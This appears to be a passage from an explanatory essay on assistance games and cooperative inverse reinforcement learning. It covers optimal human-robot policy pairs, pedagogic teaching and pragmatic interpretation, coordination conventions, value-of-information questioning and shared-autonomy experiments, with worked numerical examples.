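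Treating the person's policy as fixed has a practical advantage, however. Fern and colleagues estimate that policy from the user's behaviour, so their assistant can adapt to what people do. The optimal pair of policies includes one for the person, but a designer cannot make a person follow it.

Better algorithms also won't remove another difficulty with the pair problem, which is that two policies can be best responses to each other and still fall short of the optimum. Hadfield-Menell proves this with an example about lava. A person demonstrates a route in an area where several routes are equally good and she has no way to show whether she likes or dislikes lava. The robot then has to choose between a region with lava and one without. If she picks her route at random and the robot ignores which one she picked, neither can do better by changing policy alone. But both could do better if one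 route meant "go to the lava" and another meant "avoid it".

The opposite code would work equally well, so there are at least two optimal pairs. If the person uses one code and the robot assumes the other, the robot will make the wrong choice every time. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell puts "solution" in air quotes for reasons like this. An optimal pair shows how well the two players could do together, but not how a robot should act with a person who has made no agreement with it.

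### Turning two players into one

Finding an optimal pair looks extremely hard. In general, two cooperating players who each see different things face a **decentralised POMDP**. Each player has to consider what the other has seen, what the other believes the first has seen, and so on. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proves that this problem is NEXP-complete when the number of steps is limited. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time if allowed to guess, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. A POMDP with one agent is PSPACE-complete, so solving it takes only a moderate amount of memory, though possibly a very long time.

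An assistance game has only one secret, θ, and it stays the same throughout. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the pair problem into a POMDP with a single agent. They imagine a coordinator who sees the state and every action but not θ. In each round, the coordinator does three things:

1. It gives the robot an action.
2. It gives the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". She looks up her own θ and acts accordingly.
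3. It sees what she did and updates its belief about θ.

Only θ is hidden from the coordinator, so its POMDP has |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a reward parameter. The kitchen has 27 possible counter states and two dishes, which gives 54 hidden states.

The coordinator can achieve exactly what the two players can. It can reproduce any pair of policies by issuing them as instructions. The players can also carry out any coordinator policy without a real coordinator, because each of them sees everything it would see and can work out its instructions. The coordinator's best policy therefore gives the players an optimal pair of policies.

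The same argument shows that the robot can forget the history of the game. As in any POMDP, the coordinator needs only its current belief, and it shares the robot's belief about θ because both have seen the same things. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, while the person's action depends on those two things and θ itself. The state and the belief together are a **sufficient statistic**, a summary of the history that loses nothing relevant. If two histories leave the counter in the same state and the robot 60% sure that the person wants a sandwich, the robot can treat them identically.

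This requires the person to know what the robot believes. In the model, she can calculate it because she knows the prior and has seen all the actions the robot has seen, but this would be hard for a real person making lunch.

In a general decentralised POMDP, the coordinator would also have to track each player's private observations, which accumulate during the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that finding an optimal pair is NEXP-hard again if each player sees only part of the world, as when the robot can look into the pantry and the person can't. The problem would disappear if the players could communicate everything they observe.

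The reduction has a cost, which is that the coordinator has a huge number of possible instructions:

|Aᴿ| · |Aᴴ|^|Θ|

In the kitchen this is 4 × 4² = 64. With ten dishes instead of two, it is more than four million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) eliminates the exponential factor. The person knows everything relevant, so for any given robot plan, an algorithm can calculate her best action for each θ directly instead of searching through all the rules.

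The remaining problem is still hard. Fern and colleagues proved that even finding the best response to a fixed person is PSPACE-complete, although their proof relies on an unusual case in which her actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied repeated games in which each round consists of one action by the person and one reply. If θ could take ten values in the office-supplies task, there would be 3¹⁰ × 3³, or about 1.6 million, pairs of policies. Their efficient algorithms guarantee that the players' average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. Practical solvers therefore rely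 on approximations or special cases.

### IRL as a restricted game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive IRL by restricting the assistance game. They divide the game into a learning phase, in which the person can act, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. They then fix the person's policy to expert demonstration and look for the robot's best response.

That best response is to use Bayesian IRL during the learning phase and then optimise the mean reward during deployment, because no more evidence will arrive.

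Different assumptions about the person's fixed policy give different IRL methods. If the person never makes mistakes, the robot should consider only the values of θ that satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the robot's best response uses Ramachandran and Amir's update. Ziebart and colleagues' exponential rule for paths is another model of a noisy expert. An engineer who uses any of these methods has chosen a policy for the person, even if they don't think of the problem as a game.

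In the office-supplies task, a perfect expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. If the robot sees two staples, its mean estimate of θ is 0.25, and it expects the 90 staples it makes to be worth 67.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who divides the range of θ into thirds, one for each of her three moves. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 1/3, its mean estimate is 1/6, and it expects its 90 staples to be worth 75. The bigger change is in what the robot learns when she makes one of each. A perfect expert does this only if θ is exactly 0.5, so the robot will almost never see it. A person who divides the range into thirds does it whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the robot can infer that the mixed batch is best.

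The person therefore has a reason to depart from expert demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstration is not always her best response to a robot that uses IRL. The robot's policy is right if she demonstrates expertly, as it assumes, but she could often do better by behaving differently.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, describes the relationship more generally on the podcast TalkRL. He says reward learning, with its separate modules for learning and acting, is equivalent to **two-phase communicative assistance**. "Two-phase" means that all the learning happens before any acting. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) defines a "communicative" game as one in which the person's actions don't affect how the world changes, so she can only provide information.

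RLHF fits this description well, because a person who compares two answers changes nothing except the estimated reward. IRL usually fits too, because the person demonstrates in one episode and the robot acts in another. The office-supplies task is two-phase but not communicative, because the person's own two items count towards the total.

If Shah's equivalence holds, an ideal assistant can do at least as well as an ideal reward learner with the same human model, because it faces the same problem with fewer restrictions. This is a strong argument for assistance as a goal, but a weaker one for building assistants in practice. Shah says that the argument concerns mathematically optimal agents and leaves aside how anyone would obtain them. A wrong human model could also hurt a flexible design more than a restricted one.

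### What changes without each restriction

Each restriction rules out particular behaviour:

| Restriction | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|
| The person gives expert demonstrations | She can choose actions for what they will teach the robot, and it can interpret them as teaching |
| Learning ends before acting begins | The robot can start on the parts of a task that it is sure about and ask about the rest later, as when it makes a pie crust before asking about the filling |
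| The learning module works without the robot's plans | The robot can skip questions whose answers wouldn't affect what it does |
| The person's actions only communicate | The robot can learn from her ordinary work and join in, for instance by fetching a mixing bowl when she starts collecting ingredients |
| The person is absent while the robot acts | She can correct it as it works |

Laidlaw and colleagues observed the last of these in Minecraft. Their assistant built the walls of a house too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest.

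Only the first row requires the person to take the robot into account. An assistance POMDP is enough for the others, since the robot can learn, ask and act in any order while the person follows a fixed policy. The three advantages Shah describes on TalkRL (the pie plan, the relevant questions and learning from ordinary work) need only an assistance POMDP. Someone who doubts that people will teach robots strategically can therefore reject the optimal pair as a guide and still accept most of the case against separating learning from acting.

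The restrictions can also be relaxed one at a time. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* studies a communicative game, but one where the robot starts acting before it learns the reward. Until it does, the robot has a reason to avoid actions it can't undo, because they may be serious mistakes under the reward it eventually learns.

The standard assistance game also has restrictions, including the assumption that both players see the whole state of the world. Without that assumption, some of the assistant's behaviour looks much less helpful. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with exactly the person's reward must sometimes choose an action that gives her less information than an otherwise equivalent one, because the choice can signal something more important that only the assistant knows. An assistant may also hide information to learn her preferences if she considers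 only the immediate results of her decisions. This second incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences directly.

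## Whether people demonstrate or teach

An IRL robot assumes expert demonstration, but a person who knows the robot is watching may have good reason to behave differently. In the office-supplies task, a short calculation shows when she should and how much she gains.

### Solving the office-supplies task

An expert makes two of the item she prefers, and makes one of each only if she values them equally (θ = 0.5). A robot that expects this makes 90 staples after seeing two staples, and 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. If it saw one of each, it would make the mixed batch, which is worth 50 at θ = 0.5, compared with 45 for 90 of either item.

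Now suppose the person plans around these replies. If she makes two of the item she prefers, the robot makes 90 more of it, and the total is 92 × max(θ, 1 − θ). If she makes one of each, the total is 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. One of each is therefore better for her whenever

51 > 92 × max(θ, 1 − θ)

This holds when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, for example, if she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each item instead, they are worth 1 and the robot's mixed batch is worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

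The robot has no reason to change its replies once she does this. After two staples, it now infers that θ is below 41/92, so its mean estimate is about 0.22 and it expects 90 staples to be worth about 70. After one of each, its mean estimate is 0.5, and the mixed batch is still best. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this solution to prove that, in some games, a person's best response to an IRL robot is not expert demonstration. The robot's replies are the same whether or not it assumes that she is teaching.

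The expected totals show how much is at stake:

| Person's behaviour | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | 69 |
| One of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| One of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |
| Expert behaviour, with a robot that already knows θ | 69.28 |

Teaching recovers about 98% of the value lost to the robot's ignorance, but that loss is only 0.4% of the total. The theorem shows that a gain exists, but its size depends on the task. If the mixed batch contained 60 of each item instead of 50, the same calculation would give a gain of about 2.4 instead of 0.27.

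The person who divides the range into thirds does worse than the expert, even though the robot learns more about θ from her moves. At θ = 0.35 she makes one of each, for a total of 51, whereas making two staples would have led to 59.8. In an assistance game, a more accurate belief is useful only if it leads the robot to act better.

### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a larger task, in which a simulated person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the task. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. Each feature of the reward is centred on a known point and fades with distance. The reward parameter gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1, so being near a point can raise or lower the reward. The robot infers the weights using Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method.

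An expert drives straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there. On a map with two good areas, this teaches the robot where the better one is and little else. An instructive driver visits both. To find such routes, the experimenters used an approximate best response, which picks the path τ that maximises

θ · φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the path's total of each feature, and φ_θ is the total the robot predicts, on average, for someone whose reward parameter is θ. The number η sets how much reward the driver will give up to teach. The rule works because a maximum-entropy robot chooses weights whose predicted totals match those it observed. A driver who wants to convey θ should therefore produce the totals that the robot associates with θ, even if the route looks odd.

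The experiment compared the two kinds of driver on 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either 3 or 10 features. The main measure was **regret**, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. A second measure compared the paths predicted from the estimated and true rewards, and a third compared the reward values. The instructive driver did better on all three. On the last two, its advantage was larger with 3 features, probably because there was less to teach.

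A second experiment varied how rational the robot assumed the driver to be, which β sets in the Boltzmann-rational model. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random driving learns nothing from any route. If it expects perfect driving, the driver can't show which reward is hers, because many rewards have the same best route. If it allows for some error, the worse routes also affect its predictions, which makes different rewards easier to distinguish.

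No people took part in these experiments. The instructive driver was an algorithm that had access to the robot's learning method and could calculate what the robot would expect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users of such robots will also choose demonstrations that teach the robot quickly, but their results show only that doing so would help.

### What people do when they have a learner

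There is good evidence that people teach when they have a human audience. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) ran two online experiments in which people moved around small grids. Some only had to do the task, while others had to show it to a partner and were paid partly or wholly according to how well the partner did afterwards.

The first experiment, with 59 people, had three possible goals. Reaching a goal revealed it, but some routes revealed it earlier. On the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were showing took the revealing route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task. People who were showing also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, although the model had not predicted this.

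The second experiment, with 58 people, was closer to teaching a preference, because the partner would have to use what they learned on a different grid. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Only the demonstrator knew which colours were safe. An efficient route to the goal would teach the partner little about the colours it doesn't touch. People who were showing took routes through several safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available. They also revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others.

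These detours help even a learner that doesn't expect them. Ho and colleagues gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm, and it recovered the true rewards better from the showing routes. But extra steps on safe tiles didn't lower anyone's score, and the two groups earned about the same number of points, so the experiment can't show how much reward people would give up to teach.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) analysed this task further to test whether people showing it simply behave more randomly than people doing it. A model of someone who cares only about the task, with adjustable randomness, fitted the people doing it but not those showing it. Adding a concern for what an observer would believe improved the fit.

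In the same paper, human observers watched the recorded routes and judged which colours were safe. Routes from the showing group raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of about 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. So in this task, better demonstrations helped more than interpreting them as lessons.

### When the learner is a robot

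People also adjust their behaviour for robots, but they can be wrong about what a robot is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot's scripted movements, gaze and apparent responsiveness led people to exaggerate their actions and change their timing, even though the robot was learning nothing.

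People who exaggerate for a robot's benefit don't fit either approach well. They are not giving expert demonstrations, and they are not following the optimal policy of an assistance game, because that policy requires them to know what the robot believes. Dallas and colleagues also argue that when a robot updates only once, after the session is over, its teachers can't see what it has learned incorrectly and so give it less varied examples.

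One remedy is for the robot to display its belief. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, studied robot arms that try to infer which object a person wants while she partly steers them. In half of the trials, a screen showed the probability the robot assigned to each object. When they could see these probabilities, the 25 people in an online study were more willing to let the robot continue on its own, and 10 people who used a real arm gave it fewer joystick commands.

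Once the person can see the display, letting go of the joystick is evidence of what she wants, so fewer commands do not necessarily mean less evidence. Suppose the screen shows an 80% probability that she wants the fork and 20% that she wants the spoon. If people let go 70% of the time when the robot's leading guess is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, her letting go should raise the probability of the fork to about 97%. A robot that uses the same human model with and without the display will not make this update.

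Hoegerman and colleagues changed the human model accordingly. In the standard model, the person weighs progress towards her goal against the effort of steering:

cost = change in distance to the goal + effort

In their version, the effort counts in proportion to the probability b(θ) that the robot already gives to her goal:

cost = change in distance to the goal + b(θ) × effort

The person has little reason to keep steering if the robot is nearly certain of the right goal, but good reason to if it is wrong. An experiment with 12 people on three kitchen tasks compared the new method with the older algorithm, both with and without the display. People gave the fewest commands with the new method in all three tasks and rated it highest. The samples were small, and the new method also gave the robot more control when the person let go, so the better human model may not explain the whole improvement.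 Still, the results suggest that designers should expect people's behaviour to change when a robot shows what it has learned.

### Reading actions as lessons

A robot that expects a person to teach can sometimes learn from what she doesn't do. People often interpret language this way. In an example from Ho, Cushman and colleagues, a friend says that he ate some of the pizza in the fridge. This would be literally true even if he had eaten all of it. But then he would have said "all", so you conclude that some is left.

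*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to assistance games. The person in the paper is **pedagogic**, meaning she considers what the robot will learn from her actions. The robot is **pragmatic**, meaning it knows this and interprets her actions accordingly. A robot that assumes expert demonstration is called **literal**.

The pedagogic person still makes mistakes, and her choices follow an exponential rule like the Boltzmann-rational one:

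P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

The difference is in Q, which in Bayesian IRL is the value of an action to someone working alone. Here Q is the total reward that the person and the robot can expect together, given the state s, the robot's belief b and the robot's current action aᴿ. An action that corrects the robot's mistaken belief can therefore have a high value even if it makes no progress on the task.

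This makes the calculation circular. What the robot learns from an action depends on how likely the person was to choose it under each θ, which in turn depends on what the robot would learn from it. Fisac and colleagues look for choices and interpretations that are consistent with each other, solving the game backwards from its last step. They assume that the person can work out the robot's belief, at least roughly, and treat her errors in doing so as part of the noise in her choices.

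In their example, also set in a kitchen, the person wants tomato soup, but the robot starts out believing that she probably wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. When she waits on her second turn, a literal robot doesn't learn enough to change its plan. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it concludes that she wants soup, and it purées the tomatoes.

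With four possible recipes and no initial bias towards any of them, the pairs cooked the right dish this often:

| How reliably the person chooses | Expert and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

These gains are far larger than in the office-supplies task. Four recipes that share ingredients are easy to confuse, and a wrong guess earns nothing. But the people were simulated, and in every pair they behaved as the robot's model of them predicted. The table therefore shows the value of teaching and pragmatic interpretation when the robot is right about the person. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is worse than the reverse.

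With artificial teachers, too, the benefits are largest when demonstrations are scarce. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports a score that combines how accurately a learner infers goals and how reliably it reaches them. With 100 demonstrations per goal, literal learners with naive teachers scored 0.15, pragmatic learners with naive teachers scored 0.52, and pragmatic learners with pedagogical teachers scored 0.62, so most of the improvement came from the learner. Ho and colleagues found the reverse with human observers, but "pragmatic" has a different meaning here. These learners practised predicting their own goals and did not reason about why a teacher had chosen an action.

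### Agreeing on a code

As in the lava example, a code works only if both players use it, and the opposite code may work just as well. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing the red button for the red object seems natural, but pressing it for the blue object works just as well if both players expect it.

If the teacher and learner use different codes, the learner can do worse than if it had no code. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) measure how often a learner infers what the teacher meant. With two concepts and two messages, a learner that shares the teacher's code scores 1. A learner that ignores the message and guesses scores ½. A learner that uses the opposite code is wrong every time and scores 0.

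In the office-supplies task, the person could also use the opposite code, making two staples to ask for paperclips, and the robot could learn to interpret them that way. At θ = 0.8, they would earn 0.4 + 72 = 72.4, and neither would gain by abandoning the code alone. But if she makes two paperclips because she wants paperclips and the robot still uses the opposite code, they earn only 1.6 + 18 = 19.6.

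Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the objection and call programming both players "clearly infeasible in reality". A designer also cannot assume that sensible players will end up with the same code. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that many cooperative tasks have several optimal strategies, and that two separately trained agents may not learn compatible ones. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) relates this to the equilibrium-selection problem in game theory, where players have to settle on one of several stable outcomes.

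The best reply is that actions already have an ordinary meaning, which both players can use as a starting point. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate this with a block-building task. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Call the two possible shapes wide and tall. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the person wants the wide shape. The reasoning then has three steps:

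1. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. Someone who wants the wide shape always builds at the side, and someone who wants the tall one does so half the time. If she builds at the side, the robot's probability for the wide shape rises only to 33%, so it puts its own block on top and makes the tall shape.
2. A person who foresees this and wants the tall shape should build on top, because the literal robot will then be certain of what she wants. If she wants the wide shape, she should build at the side, which at least gives the robot some evidence for it.
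3. A pragmatic robot works through the first two steps. When it sees a block at the side, it concludes that she wants the wide shape and adds the other side block.

The second step works only if she allows for a small chance that the literal robot makes a mistake. Otherwise she would get the tall shape wherever she put her block, so she would have no reason to prefer the top.

Nobody had to arrange this code in advance. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies whenever it gives every goal its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The office-supplies task meets neither condition, since there are only three moves for infinitely many values of θ, and a person with θ = 0.49 loses a little reward by sending the right signal.

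Yang and colleagues describe a more gradual version. The learner first interprets each action as if the teacher weren't teaching. The teacher then favours actions that the learner will interpret correctly, and the learner updates its interpretation in turn. If the two block shapes start out equally likely and the teacher places a block at the side, the robot's confidence in the wide shape rises from 67% to 80% to 86%, and approaches 100% as the process continues. But both players have to start with the same assumptions about how a person who isn't teaching would behave. The process also makes no progress if those assumptions predict the same behaviour for every goal. For example, if a person who isn't teaching would press two unlabelled buttons at random whatever their goal, the robot's confidence stays at 50% however long the players reason.

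In those cases, they need something else to break the tie. People often use **focal points**, solutions that stand out to everyone, such as matching a red button with a red object. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) points out that focal points usually depend on labels and a shared context, so a robot can use them only if it knows what stands out to people. A small difference in how well the solutions work can also break the tie. In the office-supplies task, the opposite code is slightly worse than the natural one because the person wastes her own two items, and both players can work this out. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) uses the same kind of difference to let separately trained agents communicate on the first attempt. Some messages take more effort to send than others, and some intentions are more common, so agents can, for example,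 reserve the message that takes the least effort for the most common intention.

A robot could also learn the conventions that people already use. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* lists several ways to do this, including training the robot with models fitted to human behaviour. For robots that work with people, this seems more promising than a code derived from first principles. The same paper notes that agents designed to coordinate with strangers avoid specialised conventions and fail with partners who use them. A particular person and robot can also adapt to each other through repeated play.

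Finally, the robot can go first. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the robot commits to a policy at the start of each round, and the person sees it before choosing her own, so she doesn't have to guess what the robot will do. In one example, the robot decides which doors in a maze to unlock, and the person then walks to a target that only she knows. The robot has to interpret her route in light of the doors it unlocked, because a detour may only mean that the direct way was locked. She also has to understand the robot's policy, which is much easier when the policy is a set of open doors than when it is a large neural network.

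## Whether learning should finish before acting begins

People keep revealing what they want after a demonstration ends, by answering questions, starting new tasks and objecting to mistakes. The planner in a two-step design does not use this information. On the TalkRL podcast, Shah argues that a robot should combine learning and planning, so that its plans can take into account what it expects to learn.

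His argument is about what a system does once it is running, not how developers train it. Training on human feedback could produce a model that stops halfway through a job to ask a question, or one that settles on a goal and never asks again.

### Planning around a future answer

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who might want apple, blueberry or cherry. She is at the office and the robot can't talk to her. The crust is the same for all three pies.

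Suppose the three fillings are equally likely to be the one Alice wants, and that the right pie is worth 10 to her and the wrong pie nothing. Lateness reduces the value to her by 3, and answering a question reduces it by 0.5. There is only enough flour for one crust, so the robot can't replace a wrong pie.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess a filling and bake the pie now | 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3 |
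| Wait for Alice, ask her, then start | 10 − 3 − 0.5 = 6.5 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice when she gets home, then add the filling | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |

A reward learner can either guess or wait until it has finished learning. It can't choose the plan worth 9.5, because its planner has no action for asking a question and assumes no further learning. An assistant treats asking Alice as one more action, and it plans on being able to respond to her answer.

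If the assistant were more than 95% sure that Alice wanted apple, guessing would be worth more than 9.5, so it should bake the apple pie without asking her. The advantage also depends on the assistant having something useful to do while it waits for Alice. If each filling needed its own crust, the best plan would be just to wait, which a reward learner can do too.

### Which questions are worth asking

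The **value of information** of a question is the amount by which the answer is expected to improve what the robot does next:

value of a question = E[value of the best action after the answer] − value of the best action now

In the pie example, with the crust already made, this is 10 − 3.3 = 6.7, far more than the 0.5 lost by asking the question. In his thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, Javdani (2017) credits the idea to Howard's 1966 work and contrasts it with a more common measure, the reduction in uncertainty. Researchers usually measure that reduction in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

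The two measures can rank questions differently. Shah imagines a household robot that asks its owner what time she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, then where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. The robot would learn something about θ from all three answers, but only the answer about dinner is likely to affect what it does.

Suppose the owner is equally likely to prefer any of eight paint colours, so her answer provides 3 bits. The robot has a 0.001 chance of ever painting the house, and knowing the colour would then be worth 5 units of utility. She is also equally likely to prefer either of two dinner times. Her answer to that question provides only 1 bit, but knowing the right time is worth 2 units. Each question lowers her utility by 0.5.

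| Question | Information | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint colour | 3 bits | 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 | −0.495 |
| Dinner time | 1 bit | 2 | 1.5 |

A robot that chooses questions by how much information they provide asks about paint first, which leaves its owner slightly worse off. If it keeps asking until it has no uncertainty left, it asks both questions and gains about 1 in total. A robot that chooses questions by their value asks only about dinner and gains 1.5. It can ask about paint later if the chance of painting rises above 10%, for instance because the owner has come home with brushes.

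To calculate these values, the robot has to predict what it will do later. In a two-module design, the planner makes that prediction, and the module that asks the questions doesn't have it.

Choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty works better in a narrow task, where most of what the robot doesn't know affects its next step. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this method to language-model agents that operate software tools. If a tool call fails because the user left out a detail, a question that reduces uncertainty about the user's goal will probably also help the agent fix the call.

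Even then, the robot has to decide when to stop asking. One common rule is to ask until confidence passes a threshold, but Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value of Information* that the right threshold varies from task to task. An agent that is 90% sure should probably act in a casual game but ask another question before making a medical diagnosis. Javdani gives the physical example of a robot that has to push a small button on a microwave without knowing exactly where the microwave is. The robot can stop investigating once a single forward push would hit the button wherever the microwave might still be. The most valuable sequence of tests is extremely hard to compute, so he developed approximations that aim to gather just enough information for a decision.

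### Asking in practice

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model assistant that estimates the value of asking before each reply. They treat the conversation as an assistance game with a fixed model of the user. The assistant works in four steps:

1. It lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
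2. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answers and updates the weights.
3. It scores the best action it could take after each answer, averages the scores and subtracts the cost of the exchange to the user.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting at once.

On simulated household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models did not gain this skill from more reasoning effort, and generally asked for less clarification as that effort increased.

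The method also accounts for users' ability to correct mistakes afterwards. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure which of two files a user wants to open. Asking carries a penalty of 0.5, and having to correct a wrong guess carries a penalty of 1. Guessing then has an average penalty of 0.3, so the assistant should open the likelier file. If the user instead wants to delete one of the files, and deleting the wrong one carries a penalty of 10, the average penalty for guessing is 3, so the assistant should ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same pattern when users could correct answers to ambiguous queries. Their assistant often inferred that asking would be no better than answering and waiting for a correction.

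A language model played the users in these experiments, and real people are less forthcoming. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people act as operators who knew facts that a planning agent needed. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. An assistant that expects full corrections will therefore act before it has asked enough questions.

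Tang and colleagues also tested whether agents can tell which questions matter. In one of their 43 planning tasks, an agent schedules rides for two vehicles. Its records show that vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the operator knows today's deadline is 10:00. The operator also knows about a new deadline for vehicle 2, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. To measure how much a fact matters, the researchers assumed the agent doesn't know whether it is true, found the plan with the best worst case, and calculated how much that plan can lose. This measure resembles the value of information but uses the worst case instead of an average.

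The importance of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. The new deadline for vehicle 1 has a score of 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 if it knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has a score of 0 in the first case and 0.141 in the second. An agent therefore has to reconsider the plan after each answer and can't just rank its questions once and ask them in that order.

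The four leading language models in the study were poor at this. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't. Their initial plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the researchers gave them every fact at the start. The operators answered only questions about specific objects, so an agent couldn't ask "Is there anything else I should know?", though a real dispatcher might well answer that. Still, the results suggest that putting learning and planning in one model doesn't by itself make the model ask good questions.

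### Helping before the goal is clear

An assistant can also learn by watching someone who isn't trying to communicate. In Shah's example, a robot fetches a mixing bowl when a person starts collecting ingredients for a pie. A reward learner that watched her make the whole pie before acting could help only with the next one.

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) tests this difference. In an earlier challenge, a helper watched a recording of a household task and then helped someone do the same task. *NOPA* removes the recording, so the helper has to infer the goal while the person is working. The helper keeps a set of possible goals, predicts what the person would do next under each, and discards the ones that don't fit what she does. It then looks for a step that is likely to be useful and that it can complete faster than she can.

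Suppose the person picks up two forks. The helper infers that she is setting two places, but not whether she will use the dining table or the coffee table. It brings two plates and hands them to her, which is useful in either case. Puig and colleagues report that this helper did significantly better than all the alternatives they tested, with both human and simulated players. *MindZero* (2026) uses the same planner with a newer way of inferring goals.

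The most detailed evidence on real robots comes from **shared autonomy**, in which a person and an automatic system work towards the person's goal at the same time. The usual approach is **predict-then-act**, where the system waits until it is confident of a single goal and then helps with that one. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead have the robot help with all the likely goals at once, by choosing the action with the best average value:

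value of action a ≈ Σ b(θ) × Q*(s, a, θ)

Here b(θ) is the probability the robot currently assigns to each goal, and Q* is the same kind of action value as in the Boltzmann-rational model. If moving forward brings a robot hand closer to every object on a table, the hand moves forward even if the robot assigns the same probability to each object being the one the person wants.

In their first study, ten people used joysticks to steer a robot arm towards a canteen, a block or a cup. They were faster with the new method than with predict-then-act, and moved the joysticks less. But they felt less in control. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." They tended to prefer predict-then-act, though the preference was not statistically significant.

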